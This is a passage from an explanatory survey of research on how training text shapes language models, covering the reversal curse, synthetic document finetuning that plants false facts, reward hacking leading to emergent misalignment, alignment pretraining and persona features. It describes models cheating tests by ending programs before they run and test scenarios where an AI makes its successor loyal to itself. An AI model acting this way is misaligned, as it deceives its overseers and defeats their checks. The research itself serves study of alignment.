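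When asked for Python definitions, the model gave the right one for most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated functions that combine multiplication and addition. Because a model might write "x + 14" whatever function it is asked about, the researchers also measured how often it gave each definition for the wrong function. The model was clearly more likely to give a definition when asked about the function it matched. The method also worked for functions such as x + 883, whose definitions and input-output pairs are probably uncommon in pretraining text.

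In another task, GPT-3.5 learnt the distances between cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337" and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The labels stood for Paris, Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos. When asked directly, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also pick out a typical food of the city's country, which requires combining the inferred location with knowledge from pretraining.

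A fine-tuned model might store its training examples and work out the rule only when asked. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. It did worse than the fine-tuned models, so the fine-tuned models probably inferred the rule during training. But the prompts held far fewer examples than the training data, and the researchers did not try to find the best prompts.

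The absolute scores were often low. In the hardest version, which used two unnamed functions at once, GPT-3.5 identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

Claude's claim that it carried the one came from explanations in its training data and did not match how it added. The definitions in this experiment are better evidence of self-knowledge, because no document explained what "rkadzu" does. However, "x + 14" only gives the output for each input, so it would be equally correct for a model that carries digits and for one that combines a rough sum with a last digit.

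Later work extended the result from functions to behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and found that it could then describe its own code as insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this finding with Treutlein's as cases where a model infers a pattern from observations scattered across its training data.

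### The reversal curse

During the chatbot experiments, two of the researchers noticed a surprising failure, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in a separate paper, *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In the main test, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than a random name.

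The training objective partly explains this. Training on the sentence raises the probability of the film given the name. The model never has to predict the name from the film, so the objective doesn't directly reward learning the fact in that direction.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing passages, reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero.

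Because of the curse, a model may be able to explain an algorithm when given its name but fail to name it when given the problem it solves. This could happen if the training corpus mentions an obscure algorithm only in sentences like "The Stoer–Wagner algorithm finds the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two." Zhao's reasoning models often named the right algorithm from the problem alone. This is compatible with the curse for well-known algorithms, because pages such as solutions to programming exercises state the problem before the algorithm's name. The curse should matter more for rare algorithms.

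But a model doesn't always need the name. Some of Zhao's models still wrote correct programs when they couldn't write any algorithm's name. Treutlein's models could also work out a function's input from its output after training only to go from input to output. The researchers suggest this worked because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert them. The link between an invented director and a film is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out in the same way.

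### Planting a false fact

The need for paraphrases suggests a way to teach a model almost any claim: have another model write thousands of different documents that take the claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly this method, called *synthetic document finetuning*, plants false facts. One of their facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They planted it in four steps:

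1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model would not bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.
4. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already gone through post-training, to predict this text.

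The model then used the false temperature in tasks that didn't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven. Training on varied documents again worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

#### Hard questioning

The researchers also tested whether the models would abandon the planted facts under pressure. They either told a model that its recent training had included a falsehood and asked it to answer from common sense, or had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. The models kept most of the planted facts, whereas a model that had only received the false claim in its prompt often gave it up. Extra reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference in Qwen3-32B.

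Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Different tests of whether the model "believes" the law can therefore give different results.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a way to get the same firmness without separate training for each fact, by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts under repeated objections more readily than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact.

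#### Probes for truth

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish true from false statements about general knowledge. The probes usually classified the planted false claim as true and the real fact as false. But they did the same for prompted models, which often gave up the claim in debate. The probes' result is therefore poor evidence of a firm belief.

A stricter probe did find a difference. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single model and added 20 topics they had not planted. They trained the probe on all but one topic each time and tested it on the topic left out. It identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier recent events.

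The planted true facts help rule out the possibility that the probe is merely detecting synthetic text. But the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of them. A planted fact can therefore be represented differently inside the model even if the model doesn't treat it as false.

### Beliefs that do not guide later training

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that a model can pass such tests and still not generalise from later training in the way its stated belief suggests. They studied "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit by cheating, for instance by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, an example of *emergent misalignment*. Telling the model in the system prompt during training that the cheating is acceptable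 largely prevents this wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. When it then learnt to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

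Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances took on those stances when they learnt to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more predictably than they can override an old one.

Baines and colleagues found a similar split between statements and actions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter and fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter also maximised profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit lowered this to 13%. The model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

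### Text about AI itself

Many documents on the web, from science fiction to safety research, describe how AI systems behave or might behave. If a language model in the role of an AI assistant draws on these descriptions, stories about treacherous AI could make it less trustworthy. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens.

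The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For two more models, they added synthetic papers, news articles and stories about AI systems in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The AI behaves well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers based the rest on a textbook and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training:

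| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good accounts had by far the largest effect, and it extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad accounts do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so 51% may reflect no preference. The textbook scenarios also showed no increase.

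These documents demonstrate the behaviour as well as describe it, although in the third person. They show AI systems making choices and explain why the systems rejected the alternative.

#### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used examples of good answers and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model pretrained with added good accounts did so 9% of the time.

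The model trained with added accounts of bad behaviour ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has learnt to represent. But when they added the accounts only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

The group's online summary of *Alignment Pretraining* adds that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards the rates they had before post-training. Post-training may therefore have hidden the earlier tendencies without removing them.

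#### Are the test and the models too simple?

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an assistant, and point out that 6.9B models can't handle long tasks with tools. They used their compute to train models on several corpora rather than to train a single, more capable model, and had enough for only one run per corpus. They gave every model practice with multiple-choice questions, so unfamiliarity with the format shouldn't explain the differences between models.

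OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the results hold for a more capable model. The researchers trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice's good or bad accounts, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks.

On Tice's own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all the models usually chose well. On tests with realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad accounts mostly scored about the same, at or above the level of a model trained on neither. On one of these tests, the model trained on bad accounts did better. When the models worked on tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

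The effect can also occur in larger models, but in this case it did not extend far beyond questions that resemble the documents. The study doesn't show that model size caused this limit, because the post-training also differed and deliberately included no safety training. The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that adding the documents earlier might have worked better.

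### Persona features

Tice and colleagues compared the models' choices but did not examine how the documents changed the models internally. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They left its pretraining text unchanged and fine-tuned it on insecure code or on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

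The researchers split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after this fine-tuning. They then tested the most promising ones by adding them to the activations or subtracting them. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

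In pretraining text, this feature is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, so the model also takes on that character's other behaviour. As few as 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the effect of the insecure code, which fits this account.

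However, the researchers looked for matching text in WebText, an older collection, rather than in the data they used to find the features. A feature can also be active on a document that did nothing to create it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in four open-weight models. They found text about villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these documents, rewritten as answers to questions, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and a third of the answers from the model with that rate were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents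 produced 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model.

Both the subject matter and the form of the text therefore contribute. The villain may already exist in the model, and fine-tuning may only have to connect it to the role of assistant. A web page about a villain doesn't make that connection.

Much of this text has nothing to do with AI, so Tice's filter would have left a lot of it in the corpus. This might help explain why Tice's group found that adding accounts of well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. The group has released its models, so researchers could check whether the added accounts changed persona features or something else.

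### Adding text during pretraining or afterwards

Most of these experiments added text to a model that had already finished pretraining:

| Study | Starting point | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, main models | Untrained | About 5.5 billion tokens, 1% of the total |
| Tice and colleagues, latest addition | Pretrained | 500 million tokens, mixed equally with earlier data |
| OpenAI | Pretrained | 340 million tokens, unmixed |
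| Baines and colleagues | Pretrained | Up to 1 billion tokens, including ordinary text |
| Berglund and colleagues | Pretrained | 300 paraphrases per chatbot |
| Slocum and colleagues | Post-trained | 40,000 documents per fact, mixed equally with web pages |
| Jose and Stastny | Post-trained | 56,000 documents, mixed equally with web pages |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Post-trained | Up to 96,000 short examples |

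Tice and colleagues provide the only direct comparison between adding descriptions throughout pretraining and adding them late. After post-training, the model trained on good accounts throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, did so 15.2% of the time. For choices of this kind, the effect of late additions is a reasonable guide to the effect of similar text throughout pretraining.

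Experiments that add documents late in training probably exaggerate the effect of each document. Before post-training, the models changed more when the documents came late. In a late addition, a single subject can make up half the text or more, and little other training follows to weaken its effect. A few thousand pages scattered through an ordinary corpus would make up a much smaller share of the text, and training on the rest could dilute their effect.

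Fine-tuning experiments can also make a claim look harder to learn than it would be in pretraining. A document about baking cakes at 450 °F contradicts what the model has already learnt about baking, whereas a true description in a pretraining corpus usually agrees with the text around it.

The two kinds of experiment differ most on skills. The fine-tuned models could already write German, program in Python and do arithmetic. A description can direct a model to use such a skill, but these experiments can't show whether descriptions help a model learn it. None of them added descriptions of an algorithm during pretraining. To test this, researchers could invent a procedure and train models from scratch on either descriptions or demonstrations of it. Baines and colleagues did this with their charter, but at a later stage of training. The models might have to be fairly large, because in Baines's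 experiments up to 50 million tokens of documents had no effect on the behaviour of a model with 4 billion parameters.
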